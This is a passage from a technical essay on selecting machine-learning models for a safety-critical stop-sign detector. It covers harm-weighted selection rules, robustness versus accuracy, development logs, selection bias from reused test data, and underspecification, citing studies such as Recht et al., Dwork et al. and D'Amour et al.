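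But the answer depends on the assumptions. If the car met 100 signless scenes for every sign, the break-even ratio would be about 25. The false-alarm counts are also very small. If two equally good detectors raised eight false alarms between them, chance alone would produce a split of six to two or wider about 29% of the time. The team should try several plausible values for each assumption and check whether the same model comes out best each time.

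Weighting errors by the harm they do becomes more important when there are many kinds of error. Hawkins and colleagues describe a system that sorts patients with retinal disease into urgent, semi-urgent, routine and observation cases. Classifying an urgent case as observation does more harm than classifying a semi-urgent case that way. A table of true classes against predicted ones shows how often each mistake occurs. In their example, the model called urgent patients routine 13 times, and one human specialist did so 20 times. Multiplying each count by the harm of that mistake and adding the results gives the total harm for each model.

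A more cautious rule is to choose the model with the largest margin over whichever threshold it comes closest to failing. Under this rule the team would choose E, which clears the tighter threshold by 23 signs, while F clears it by only two. The margin gives some protection if the road is harder than the test pictures or if the test score overstates the model's performance. The team doesn't have to estimate how much harm each kind of error does, but the rule ignores that harm, so it could lead them to choose a model that misses many more signs overall. As applied here, the rule also leaves out false alarms, which the team could include by expressing every margin in standard errors.

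The team could also choose the simplest model that passes. Hawkins and colleagues give an example in which developers add a penalty during training for each artificial neuron, to keep the network no larger than necessary. Small models run faster, and their robustness is more practical to prove mathematically. Simplicity is a poor guide to harm, though, so it is best used to decide between models whose scores are too close to separate.

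These rules select different models. Minimising expected harm favours F if misses are very harmful, the margin rule favours E, simplicity would favour D if D were the smallest, and an equally weighted average of the two detection scores favours C. A team that chose its rule after the test could reasonably justify releasing any of the four. It should therefore write down the rule, its assumptions about the harm from each kind of error, and the thresholds before the test.

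### Whether extra robustness should count

Paterson and colleagues suggest a different way to make the final choice, which is to plot the passing models by their misses and false alarms and choose a Pareto-optimal one with the best balance. They don't include robustness as a separate criterion here, so a model that barely meets the robustness requirement is as eligible as one that far exceeds it. They also don't specify whether the plotted misses include those in fog or darkness. If the plot covers only ordinary pictures, F beats C on both criteria and C drops out, although C found 11 more signs than F in varied conditions.

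Using robustness only as a pass-or-fail threshold is adequate when passing means the risk is acceptable in every condition the car will meet, and the test has enough pictures of each condition to show that the model passes. The remaining differences between models then matter mainly in ordinary driving, where the car spends most of its time.

These conditions often fail to hold. The team's list of conditions may leave out something that happens on the road, as the stop-sign list leaves out snow. The varied score may also be an average that hides a weakness in one condition, or the car may later operate somewhere with worse weather. In any of these cases, a model that comfortably exceeds the robustness requirement offers some protection beyond what the requirement guarantees. That protection is uncertain, because a detector that copes well with fog may still do badly in snow. It would still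 be sensible to keep the varied score as a criterion in the final choice, and Hawkins and colleagues list performance against robustness among the trade-offs developers should consider.

### Does robustness cost accuracy?

If robustness and ordinary performance conflict, a team that sets high requirements for both may find that no candidate passes. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) explains why the two might conflict. A model can raise its score on familiar pictures by learning shortcuts, which are clues that happen to accompany the right answer. For example, if most stop signs in the training pictures stand beside a white line painted across the road, the line helps the model detect the signs until snow covers it. Training the model to rely less on the line will make it more robust to snow but lower its score on pictures where the line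 was useful.

Early work on this conflict concerned adversarial changes, in which an attacker makes the small change to an input that does the most damage. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 image classifiers and found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that the conflict is unavoidable in a simple artificial task. The model has to tell two classes apart using one strong clue, which is right 95% of the time, and many weak clues. Each weak clue is almost useless alone, but their average is right more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can shift every weak clue slightly can make them all look as they would for the opposite class.

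The proof depends on what the model sees after such an attack. An input whose strong clue is right now looks exactly like an unaltered input from the other class whose strong clue is wrong. If the model classifies the unaltered input correctly, it must get the attacked one wrong. Inputs with a wrong strong clue make up 5% of the total, so a model with 99% accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of them. It follows that under attack the model can be right on at most a fifth of the 95% of inputs whose strong clue is right, or 19% overall. More generally, a model whose ordinary error rate is δ can have an accuracy under attack of at most

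p/(1 − p) × δ

where p is the reliability of the strong clue. A model that used only the strong clue would be right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

This result shows that more data cannot always remove the conflict. It is less relevant to a stop-sign team than it may seem, because fog doesn't change each picture in the most damaging way possible. Tsipras and colleagues also designed the task to have no clue that is both very accurate and hard to alter, whereas a stop sign's shape and lettering may well be such clues. They found that robust training could improve ordinary accuracy when training examples were scarce, most clearly in recognising handwritten digits.

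Recent evidence still shows that models trained to resist adversarial attacks are much less accurate on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of these models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. On average, the resistant models were less accurate by 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. About half of them were compared with a model of a similar design rather than the same one, but the gaps were still 4.0 to 14.0 points when only exact matches were included.

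Training for robustness to weather and poor picture quality seems to reduce performance on ordinary pictures much less. In the drone study, training with fog lowered the share of drones detected in clear air from 91.9% to 89.6%. Mean average precision fell by 9.1%, but by only about 2% under a looser rule for how well the boxes must match. The gains in fog were far larger, although the researchers used the same formula to create the fog for training and testing, so the gains might be smaller in real fog. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) also found that training with fog improved scores on foggy pictures in three sizes of a newer YOLO model, and that it helped more than cleaning up the pictures with software before detection. In *Suppress and Diversify*, the robust classifiers lost 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points on ordinary pictures and gained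 1.3 to 4.7 on degraded ones.

Even a small loss can decide whether a model passes. A stop-sign detector that found 97% of ordinary signs and then lost 2.3 percentage points, as the drone detector did, would drop to 94.7% and fail. Different kinds of robustness can also conflict. *AR2* (2025) describes a method for repairing classifiers that perform poorly on one kind of degraded picture, such as blurred ones. On one benchmark, repairing a model for one kind preserved or improved its results on another kind in 138 of 210 cases and worsened them in the other 72.

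Accuracy and robustness often rise together when researchers compare different designs rather than different ways of training one design. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. YOLO11m had the best mean average precision both in clear weather (0.682) and on average in the other conditions (0.509). They trained each detector with only one seed. The images of the other conditions also came from a different dataset, so part of the drop may not be due to weather. *CNS-Bench* (2025) also found that image classifiers with higher ordinary accuracy did better under gradual changes such as weather. In one family of models, the larger ones were more robust only to the extent that they were more accurate.

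Accuracy on ordinary data is a poor substitute for a robustness test. In *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025), accuracy on a standard set of photographs correlated at 0.99 with accuracy on a similar set, but at only about 0.6 with accuracy on sketches and other unusual pictures. A team that skipped the unusual pictures because its candidates did well on ordinary ones could easily choose the wrong model.

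The team should also judge a model's robustness by its score in bad conditions rather than by the share of its clear-weather score that it keeps. In the comparison by Mahin and colleagues, the detector Faster R-CNN kept 80% of its clear-weather score and YOLO11m kept 75%, yet Faster R-CNN scored lower in bad conditions, at 0.450, because its clear-weather score was lower to begin with. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) reports the same effect in medical images, where the model that kept most of its performance had started out weaker on most of the data sets. A threshold on the score itself avoids this mistake, since a car's safety in fog depends on whether it detects signs there, not on how much better it does in clear weather.

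### The model development log

AMLAS requires the team to keep a model development log of its important decisions and the reasons for them. Hawkins and colleagues include the choice of model type, the software used for training, changes to hyperparameters, and the effect of these choices on performance or robustness. In one of their sample entries, the developers set a threshold to keep false positives in the development data below a stated number. In another, they stopped training once the model had gone ten rounds without improving. Paterson and colleagues add the known weaknesses of the chosen model type and the improvement from each training technique. If the team combines techniques in a new way, it has to show that they still work together. The team also logs its reasons for choosing the final model.

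The test scores belong in a separate document of internal test results. This should cover every frozen candidate, including those that failed, with the scores on each group of pictures and the date of the run. Hawkins and colleagues describe the document as recording the results of running "the ML model", which a team could take to mean the winner alone. The log should identify each candidate's seed, settings and version of the training data, and say which models the team discarded based on validation data and why. It should also state the rule for the final choice, the date the team adopted it, and why the team preferred the winner to each of the other passing models.

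Failed candidates deserve this effort partly because they help developers find out what went wrong. An assessor also needs to know about them to judge the winner's score. An assessor who sees only that F detected 1,919 of 2,000 signs in varied conditions can't tell whether F was one of six candidates or one of 600, and with 600 it is much more likely that F passed by luck.

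## How choosing by test score makes the score misleading

A model's test score depends on how good the model is and on luck with the particular pictures in the test. If the team picks a model before testing it, good and bad luck cancel out on average, so the score is unbiased. If the team tests several models and keeps the one with the highest score, it tends to keep one whose score was raised by luck. The winner's score is then biased upward because the test pictures were used to choose it, even though they played no part in training.

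If two candidates have the same true detection rate and independent errors, each has about an even chance of scoring above that rate. The higher score falls below the true rate only if both scores do, which happens about one time in four, so the winner's score is too high about three times in four. *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) states the general point that an estimate can be unbiased for every model before selection and still be optimistic for the selected one. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions, where the option with the highest estimated value tends to be worth less than estimated.

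### The best of 100 equally good candidates

Suppose all 100 candidates in the illustrative pool have a true detection rate of 95% on ordinary pictures, and their errors are independent. Measure each error in standard errors and treat it as normally distributed. Write Φ(z) for the probability that one error lies below z. The probability that all K errors lie below z is then Φ(z)ᴷ, which also describes the largest error, since the largest lies below z only if they all do. Differentiating gives the density of the largest error, and averaging z over that density gives its expected value:

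expected largest error = ∫ z × K × φ(z) × Φ(z)ᴷ⁻¹ dz

Here φ is the normal density, the derivative of Φ. The integral has no simple solution for large K, but a computer can evaluate it. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 2.508 for K = 100. The standard error in the pool is 0.487 percentage points, so the winner's score is about 1.2 points too high on average. The team would see a score of about 96.2% from a winner that detects 95% of signs.

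The table shows the expected bias in percentage points for other numbers of candidates and pictures, again with a true rate of 95%. The normal approximation makes the figures slightly too high, especially for small test sets, because a score near 100% has less room to rise than to fall.

| Candidates | Bias in standard errors | 500 pictures | 2,000 pictures | 8,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
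| 2 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.19 | 1.10 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.44 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 2.68 | 1.34 | 0.67 |

The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. Most of it is already present with ten candidates, and going from 100 to 200 adds only about 0.1 points. For K candidates with independent normal errors, the bias is at most √(2 ln K) standard errors. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) derives this limit as part of a more general result. For 100 candidates the limit is 3.03 standard errors, well above the actual 2.51, so it is more useful for showing how the bias grows than for estimating its size.

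Using four times as many pictures halves the bias in percentage points, which is why De la Pena and colleagues call selection bias mainly a small-sample problem. But for equally good candidates the standard error halves too, so the winner of 100 still scores 2.5 standard errors too high on average, whatever the size of the test. A 95% lower confidence bound subtracts only 1.645 standard errors. It lies below the winner's true rate only if none of the 100 scores is more than 1.645 standard errors too high, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%.

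### Candidates that make the same mistakes

Candidates tested on the same pictures rarely have independent errors. If the test happens to contain many signs behind branches, for example, most candidates will score low. This shared luck raises or lowers all the scores together, so it doesn't affect which candidate wins.

Suppose every pair of candidates has the same correlation r between their errors. Each error, in standard errors, then consists of a shared part and a part of the candidate's own:

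error = √r × shared luck + √(1 − r) × own luck

The part of the error that all candidates share averages zero over many test sets, whichever candidate wins. Only the part specific to each candidate contributes to the bias, so the expected bias is √(1 − r) times its value for independent errors. Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed how to derive such results for any common correlation from the uncorrelated case. For the best of 100 candidates, the bias falls from 1.22 points to 0.86 if r is 0.5, and to 0.39 if r is 0.9.

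The team can estimate r from the candidates' results on individual pictures, because if the pictures are independent, those results have the same correlation as the overall scores. Suppose two candidates each miss 100 of the 2,000 signs. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would share about five missed signs. If they share about 52, r is roughly 0.5. Candidates that differ only in their random seed may well share more mistakes than candidates of different designs. If so, choosing among 100 seeds would produce less bias than choosing among 100 designs.

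The bias is also smaller if some candidates really are better than others. The winner can't have been luckier than the luckiest candidate in the pool, so the figures for equally good candidates are an upper limit on the bias. Suppose the candidates' true rates have a standard deviation of 0.49 points, about the same as the errors, and both are normally distributed. The winner of 100 will then score about 1.7 points above the pool's average, and roughly half of that lead is luck and half is real. Choosing the highest score is therefore still a sensible way to find a good model, but it is a mistake to quote that score as a measurement of how good the model is.

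### Weak candidates that pass

Selection bias doesn't always matter to safety. If a model with a true rate of 96% scores 97%, the score is misleading, but the model still meets a 95% requirement. A false pass, in which a model passes although its true rate is below the threshold, is more serious.

Suppose all 100 candidates have a true rate of 94.5% in both ordinary and varied conditions, so none meets either requirement. With a pass mark of 1,900 signs, each candidate has a 17.6% chance of passing any one test. With only one test, the team should expect about 18 false passes and would almost certainly get at least one.

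A second threshold helps a great deal if the two tests are independent, because a weak candidate then has to be lucky twice. The probability of passing both is 0.176², or about 3.1%, so the expected number of false passes falls from 18 to about three. But the probability of at least one is still high:

1 − (1 − 0.031)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 96%

Statisticians call this the family-wise error rate, which here means the probability that at least one unacceptable candidate is declared acceptable. A team that trained 100 candidates like these would very probably find one that passed both tests and release it, even though it violated both requirements.

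Correlation between candidates lowers the chance of at least one false pass without changing the expected number of false passes. If r is 0.5 on each test, that chance drops to about half. The average is still three, so when false passes occur, there are usually several at once. Six passing candidates therefore don't give a team six separate pieces of evidence that its models are good.

The second threshold helps less if both tests use the same base images. For example, a team might create its varied pictures by adding artificial fog and rain to the ordinary ones. A candidate that happened to do well on those particular signs in clear air will often do well on them in fog too. If the correlation between a candidate's errors on the two tests is 0.5, its chance of passing both rises from 3.1% to about 7.3%. If it detected exactly the same signs in both tests, the chance would return to 17.6%,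 the same as without the second test. The team can avoid this by using different signs in the two groups, photographed at different places.

The stricter mark of 1,917 makes false passes much rarer. A candidate with a true rate of 94.5% reaches it on one test about 0.35% of the time. In a pool of 100 such independent candidates, the chance that at least one will pass a given test is still about 30%.

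### Choosing at random among the models that pass

Choosing at random among the models that pass removes the bias that comes from taking the highest score, but some bias remains because luck helps some models pass. Among candidates with a true rate of exactly 95%, about half get at least 1,900 signs right on a given test, and those that do average about 95.4%. A model chosen at random from this group therefore has a score about 0.4 points too high on average, compared with 1.2 points for the best of 100.

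Choosing the smallest or fastest of the passing models has the same drawback, unless size or speed is itself related to the scores. Raising the pass mark lets fewer weak models pass, but those that do must have been luckier. If a model with a true rate of 95% reaches 1,917 signs, its score is on average about one point too high. A model with a true rate of 97% would reach 1,917 almost every time, so passing is little evidence of luck and its score has hardly any bias.

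### Repeated rounds of testing

All the calculations so far assume that the team tests a fixed list of candidates once, so the test results affect which candidate the team chooses but not what the candidates are. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that it is easy to allow for the number of models tested if the whole list is known and doesn't depend on the test data.

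Suppose instead that the team finds that its best candidate misses signs against a low sun, adds similar pictures to the training data, retrains and repeats the test. Part of any improvement will be real, but part may be a better fit to those 2,000 test pictures. After several rounds, no one can list a set of candidates that existed independently of the test. Dwork and colleagues call this reuse adaptive because each step depends on earlier results.

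To show how much damage adaptive reuse can do, they generated 20,000 artificial records, each with 10,000 random numbers and a label chosen by coin toss. They used half the records for training and held out the other half. Because the numbers are unrelated to the labels, no classifier can have a true accuracy above 50%. Their imaginary analyst keeps the numbers whose correlation with the label has the same sign in both halves and is at least one standard deviation from zero in each. She then adds up 500 of these numbers, reversing the sign of those with a negative correlation, and predicts the label from the sign of the total. This classifier appeared to be right more than 63% of the time on the held-out data.

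A short calculation explains the figure. Chance alone puts a correlation more than one standard deviation above zero 15.9% of the time, and equally often below it, so about 2 × 0.159² × 10,000 ≈ 504 of the numbers will pass the analyst's check. In the held-out data, each of these is shifted towards the correct label by an average of about 0.015 of its standard deviation. That is far too little to be useful alone, but the shifts of about 500 numbers add up to 7.6, and the standard deviation of their total is √500 ≈ 22.4. The total is on average about 0.34 standard deviations on the correct side of zero, which gives the right sign 63% of the time.

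If the analyst had tested a fixed list of 10,000 useless classifiers on the same held-out data, she would have expected the best to score only about 51.9%. Both methods use the held-out data about 10,000 times, but the adaptive method inflated the score much more because it combined hundreds of small flukes, whereas picking the best from a fixed list uses only one.

How much the team learns from each test also matters. Dwork and colleagues use the fact that results recorded in k bits can take at most 2ᵏ different forms. If a team trains ten models in turn and learns only whether each one passed, there are at most 1,024 possible sequences of results, so its training process could lead to at most 1,024 different models at the next step. If it instead sees the number of signs detected each time, from 0 to 2,000, there are about 10³³ possible sequences. Detailed lists of failures reveal still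 more, but developers need them to improve a model.

The analyst in this experiment extracted far more from her held-out data than most development teams would, so we can't assume that a stop-sign detector's score would also be off by 13 points. Experiments are needed to measure how much reuse inflates scores in practice. But the example from Dwork and colleagues does show that held-out data can become untrustworthy even if no model trains on them directly. They also propose an algorithm that limits what each test reveals about the data.

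### When the search leads to a worse model

Repeated testing can also lead the team to choose a model that is worse than another candidate. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (2023) distinguishes this problem, called over-fitting in model selection, from selection bias, which makes the winner's score too high. Selection bias can occur even when all the candidates are equally good, in which case the choice does no harm.

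Cawley and Talbot (2010) demonstrated this kind of over-fitting in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They generated 1,000 artificial data sets of 64 examples each and trained a classifier on each one. They tuned its settings using cross-validation, which divides the data into parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. The average cross-validation error kept falling as the tuning went on. The true error, which they could calculate because they had created the data, fell for about 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, because the tuning was by then fitting chance patterns in the 64 examples.

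They then compared two versions of the classifier on 13 standard data sets. The simple version has one setting that controls how it measures the similarity of two examples, and the flexible version has a separate setting for each feature. If all its settings are equal, the flexible version works the same way as the simple one, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. But the simple version had a significantly lower error on most of the data sets, while the flexible version did on only one. On the heart disease data, the flexible version did better on the score used for tuning, but its error on separate test data was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simple version.

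Cawley and Talbot also measured how far tuning can distort a reported score. In one procedure, they tuned the classifier once on all the data, then estimated its error by cross-validation on the same data. In the other, they repeated the tuning within each round of cross-validation, using only the data not held out for testing. The first procedure gave a lower error estimate on all 13 data sets, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, although the classifier had only two settings to tune. They found that such gaps were often as large as the differences between competing learning algorithms.

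These data sets had only 140 to 1,300 training examples, so the figures don't carry over directly to a detector tested on thousands of pictures. Cawley and Talbot found that larger validation sets brought the chosen settings closer to the best ones. But a modern detector has many more than two settings. Repeated rounds of internal testing carry the same risk as tuning on validation data.

A good measurement for choosing models can therefore differ from a good one for reporting their performance. A test that understates every candidate's performance by one point still ranks them correctly, while a test that is right on average but varies widely by chance may rank them wrongly. So Cawley and Talbot argue that low variance is at least as important as lack of bias for choosing models.

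### Does a large margin make the bias harmless?

A team whose winner scores 98% against a threshold of 95% can reasonably ignore a bias of 1.2 points if it tested a frozen list of candidates once on independent pictures. A model with a true rate of 95% would have to score about six standard errors too high to reach 98% on 2,000 pictures, and the chance of that is less than one in a billion. With 100 such candidates, the chance that at least one reaches 98% is at most 100 times greater, or less than one in ten million, whether or not their errors are correlated.

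But the margin has to be large on every requirement. Candidate F in the earlier example had a comfortable margin on ordinary pictures, where it detected 1,971 signs, but it detected only 1,919 in varied conditions. A model with a true rate of 95% detects at least 1,919 about 2.6% of the time. With six such models whose errors are independent, there is about a 15% chance that at least one reaches 1,919. With 600, it is practically certain that at least one does.

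A large margin can be useless if the pictures are dependent. If 2,000 frames of 100 signs amount to only 100 independent results, as in the earlier example, and 100 candidates each have a true rate of 95% and independent errors, the chance that at least one scores 99% or more is about 98%. Adaptive reuse can also produce an error larger than the margin, and the team has no simple formula for the size of that error.

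With only 59 pictures of heavy fog, no margin is possible, because a model needs a perfect record to support a claim of 95% detection. Among 100 models with a true detection rate of 95% and independent errors, there is a 99% chance that at least one has a perfect record. If a team picks a model because of its perfect record, that record is very little evidence that the model can cope with fog.

A bias that doesn't affect the pass-or-fail decision can still distort later calculations that use the score. Suppose 100 candidates all have a true rate of 98%, which easily meets the 95% requirement. Their best score on 2,000 pictures will average about 98.7%. An estimate of expected harm based on that score would put the miss rate at about 1.3% instead of 2%, leaving out more than a third of the missed signs.

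## What experiments have found about reused test data

Most evidence on how much reusing test data inflates scores comes from public benchmarks and competitions, where many developers test models on the same data for years. Researchers can measure this inflation by running those models on data nobody has used before. The main studies date from 2019 and 2020.

### New test sets for two old benchmarks

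Researchers use CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs, to compare image classifiers. By 2019 they had done so for almost ten years, often tuning hyperparameters directly on the test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for each collection by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new images from the larger collection that had supplied the old ones. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals and paid online workers to check the labels.

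Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the order of the models hardly changed, as these five CIFAR-10 models show:

| Original rank | Original accuracy | New accuracy | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 |
| 6 | 97.1% | 93.0% | 5 |
| 16 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 14 |
| 23 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 24 |
| 30 | 88.5% | 77.5% | 30 |

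A straight line fits the CIFAR-10 results well:

new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%

A model that was one point better on the old images was about 1.7 points better on the new ones. On ImageNet the figure was 1.1. Recent models' lead grew on the new images, whereas it should have shrunk if their high scores came from quirks of the old ones. Recht and colleagues conclude that reuse is an unlikely explanation for the drop. They can't rule out that reuse inflated every model's old score by about the same amount, since that would leave the order and the leads unchanged.

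A safety team needs to know whether a model meets the requirement, as well as how it ranks against the others. The top three models in the table would all have passed a 95% requirement on the old images. On the new images, only the first scores above 95%, and its confidence interval runs from 94.5% to 96.4%. A team that used the old images would have chosen the right model, but the new results don't support the claim that it meets the requirement.

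### Why a drop need not be selection bias

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts:

old score − new score = (old score − true rate on old kind of image) + (true rate on old kind − true rate on new kind) + (true rate on new kind − new score)

The first part contains any inflation from reuse. The second is the difference in difficulty between the two kinds of image, and the third is sampling error in the new test. With 10,000 images, the sampling error is at most about one point, far too small to explain a drop of 11. But the researchers couldn't separate the first part from the second using a single model's results, so they had to compare many models.

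"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" also showed how much a change in scores can depend on which photographs are selected. Several workers looked at each Flickr photograph, and the researchers recorded the share who agreed that it showed the named object. They then built three correctly labelled ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs. On the set used for the main comparison, where agreement averaged 73%, models scored 11.8 points lower than on the original images. They scored 3.2 points lower on the set with 85% average agreement and 2.1 points higher on the set with 93%.

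The main set was supposed to match the original images in agreement. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that it didn't, because of a selection bias that affected the images rather than the models. Only about ten workers had judged each photograph, so the measured agreement was partly luck. The Flickr pool probably contained many more hard photographs than ImageNet did, and some of these got high agreement by chance. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping fair coins ten times each and keeping those that always land heads. The coins look rigged, but about half of their next flips will be tails.

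When 40 workers judged each image, agreement averaged 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this difference left only an estimated 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point accuracy drop unexplained. That remainder includes any effect of reuse and any other difference between the two sets, which the experiment could not separate.

A team would face the same uncertainty if its chosen stop-sign detector scored 96% on the internal test data and 93% on pictures taken the following winter. The detector may have scored well on the first test partly by luck, or the winter pictures may be harder. If the team also runs the rejected candidates on the winter pictures and they all lose about three points, harder pictures are the more likely cause, but if only the chosen detector loses that much, selection bias is more likely.

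### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle, a website that runs machine-learning competitions, removes the difference in difficulty between test sets by dividing each competition's test examples at random into a public part and a private part. Entrants see their public score after each submission and can use it to improve the next one, but the private scores stay hidden until the end and decide the winner. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least a thousand submissions before the deadline.

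They looked most closely at the 34 competitions that ranked entrants by accuracy. In most of these, the average gap between public and private accuracy was under two points, and either one was about as likely to be higher. Inflation should be worst among the submissions with the highest public scores, so they also examined the top tenth. In the four competitions with the most submissions, the gaps in this group were about one point at most, and in one of the four the private scores were higher.

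There were still some signs of over-fitting. Roelofs and colleagues calculated how large a gap randomly dividing the test examples would produce, and many submissions had larger gaps. These were most common in the top tenth of submissions and least common among each team's first submission, which is the pattern reuse would cause. However, the calculation treats submissions as independent, and many were probably near-copies of each other. With hundreds of thousands of test examples, even a gap too small to matter can also be larger than chance would produce.

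Five competitions had much larger average gaps. In one, the organisers had not divided the data at random. Another had a public test set of only 90 examples, and two had private sets of 209 and 100. The fifth had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues don't count these as over-fitting, partly because the gap was smaller among the very best submissions. They suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set that developers will reuse, but warn that a reliable recommendation needs broader study.

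The size of the test sets partly explains this good news. The most popular competition had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public test examples, so the standard error was at most 0.1 points. Even if all the submissions had been independent and equally good, the expected selection bias would have been less than half a point, based on the limit of √(2 ln K) standard errors. A team with 2,000 test pictures can't expect the same protection, because its standard error would be much larger.

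The results are more informative about adaptive reuse. In the worst case, the error grows roughly as √(k/n) for k tests on n examples, which would be tens of percentage points for this competition. The error among real entrants was far smaller. Dwork and colleagues' artificial analyst, whose useless classifier appeared 63% accurate, is therefore a poor guide to what people usually do.

Overfitting to reused test data can still happen when someone tries to raise the public score. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle competition on detecting the Higgs boson, with close to 2,000 participants. The team in first place on the public leaderboard had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to increase its public score, and it finished eighth on the private leaderboard.

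One proposed defence is to tell developers less about their scores. In *The Ladder* (2015), Blum and Hardt designed a leaderboard that gives entrants a new score only when a submission improves on their previous best. They tried it on 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, and the rankings were very close to Kaggle's own. That competition had little over-fitting to prevent, since the leading submissions did slightly worse on the public examples than on the private ones. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) later reported a weakness in the method that causes severe over-fitting when the sample is small, which is when a safety team would most need the method.

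### Models that make the same mistakes

Similarity between models may be one reason reuse does so little damage. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, examined 66 ImageNet classifiers of many designs. They counted two models as agreeing on an image if both were right or both were wrong. The models agreed on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected from models with the same accuracies but independent mistakes. All 66 were right on 27.8% of the images, and all 66 were wrong on 4.7%.

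They found even more agreement in an automated search for good network designs on CIFAR-10. Twenty designs picked at random from the search had an average accuracy of 96.8% and agreed on 97.5% of images. That sounds as if they were almost the same model, but two accurate models agree on most images whatever they do. If each model misses a share μ of the images and they agree on a share η, the correlation between their errors is

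r = 1 − (1 − η) / (2μ(1 − μ))

This gives a correlation of about 0.6 for the twenty designs, and the same for the 66 ImageNet models if we treat them all as having average accuracy. At that correlation, the models' similarity removes a little over a third of the bias from picking the best of several equally good models. For the best of 100 candidates on 2,000 pictures, the bias would fall from about 1.2 points to 0.8, which a team would still have to allow for.

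Mania and colleagues also calculated how many models a test set can support. With 50,000 images and a true accuracy of 75.6%, a standard calculation gives a 95% probability that the scores of 257,397 models will all be within one percentage point of their true accuracies. This holds only if the developers fixed the list of models before testing. Accounting for similarity between the models raises the number about fourfold, and a stronger assumption about their shared mistakes raises it to around 100 million. With 2,000 images and a true accuracy of 95%, the standard calculation gives the same guarantee for only one model.

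### What equal scores can hide

These studies test whether a good score is genuine, but even a genuine score may not show how a model behaves in conditions the test did not cover. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data of the usual kind but work differently inside.

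A simple model of an epidemic shows how forecasts can fit the same data and still disagree. In the early weeks, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives the same growth as a β of 0.4 with a D of 5, so both pairs fit the early case counts equally well. Two forecasts made with the model fitted the early cases identically but predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

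To look for the same problem in image classifiers, the researchers trained 50 copies of a standard network on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points between copies. The researchers then tested the copies on artificially damaged versions of the same images. On heavily pixelated images, accuracy averaged 19.7%, and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A bigger network first trained on a huge set of other images was far more robust, but its copies also varied. Their accuracy averaged 86.2% on ordinary images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 46.2% on images with altered contrast, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

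The copies' scores on ordinary images differed by about as much as chance would produce if all the copies were equally good, so a developer who picked the copy with the best ordinary score would have been picking at random. The differences on pixelated images were mostly real, since sampling error on a test of that size is only about 0.2 points. Choosing the best of 50 copies on pixelated images would gain roughly five points over the average copy. However, D'Amour and colleagues found no reliable correlation between a copy's scores on different kinds of damage, so the best copy on pixelated images may do poorly on images with altered contrast.

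A medical system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina showed similar variation. Ten copies of the model differed more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the copies had confidence scores that matched actual results almost equally well on the four familiar camera types, but the quality of the match clearly differed on the new one. The eight classifiers in *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) also differed far more on degraded pictures than on ordinary ones.

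Underspecification limits what a robustness requirement can establish. Candidates that pass in fog, rain and glare may still differ widely in snow, and their test scores don't predict which one will do best there.

### When the selection rule changes the result

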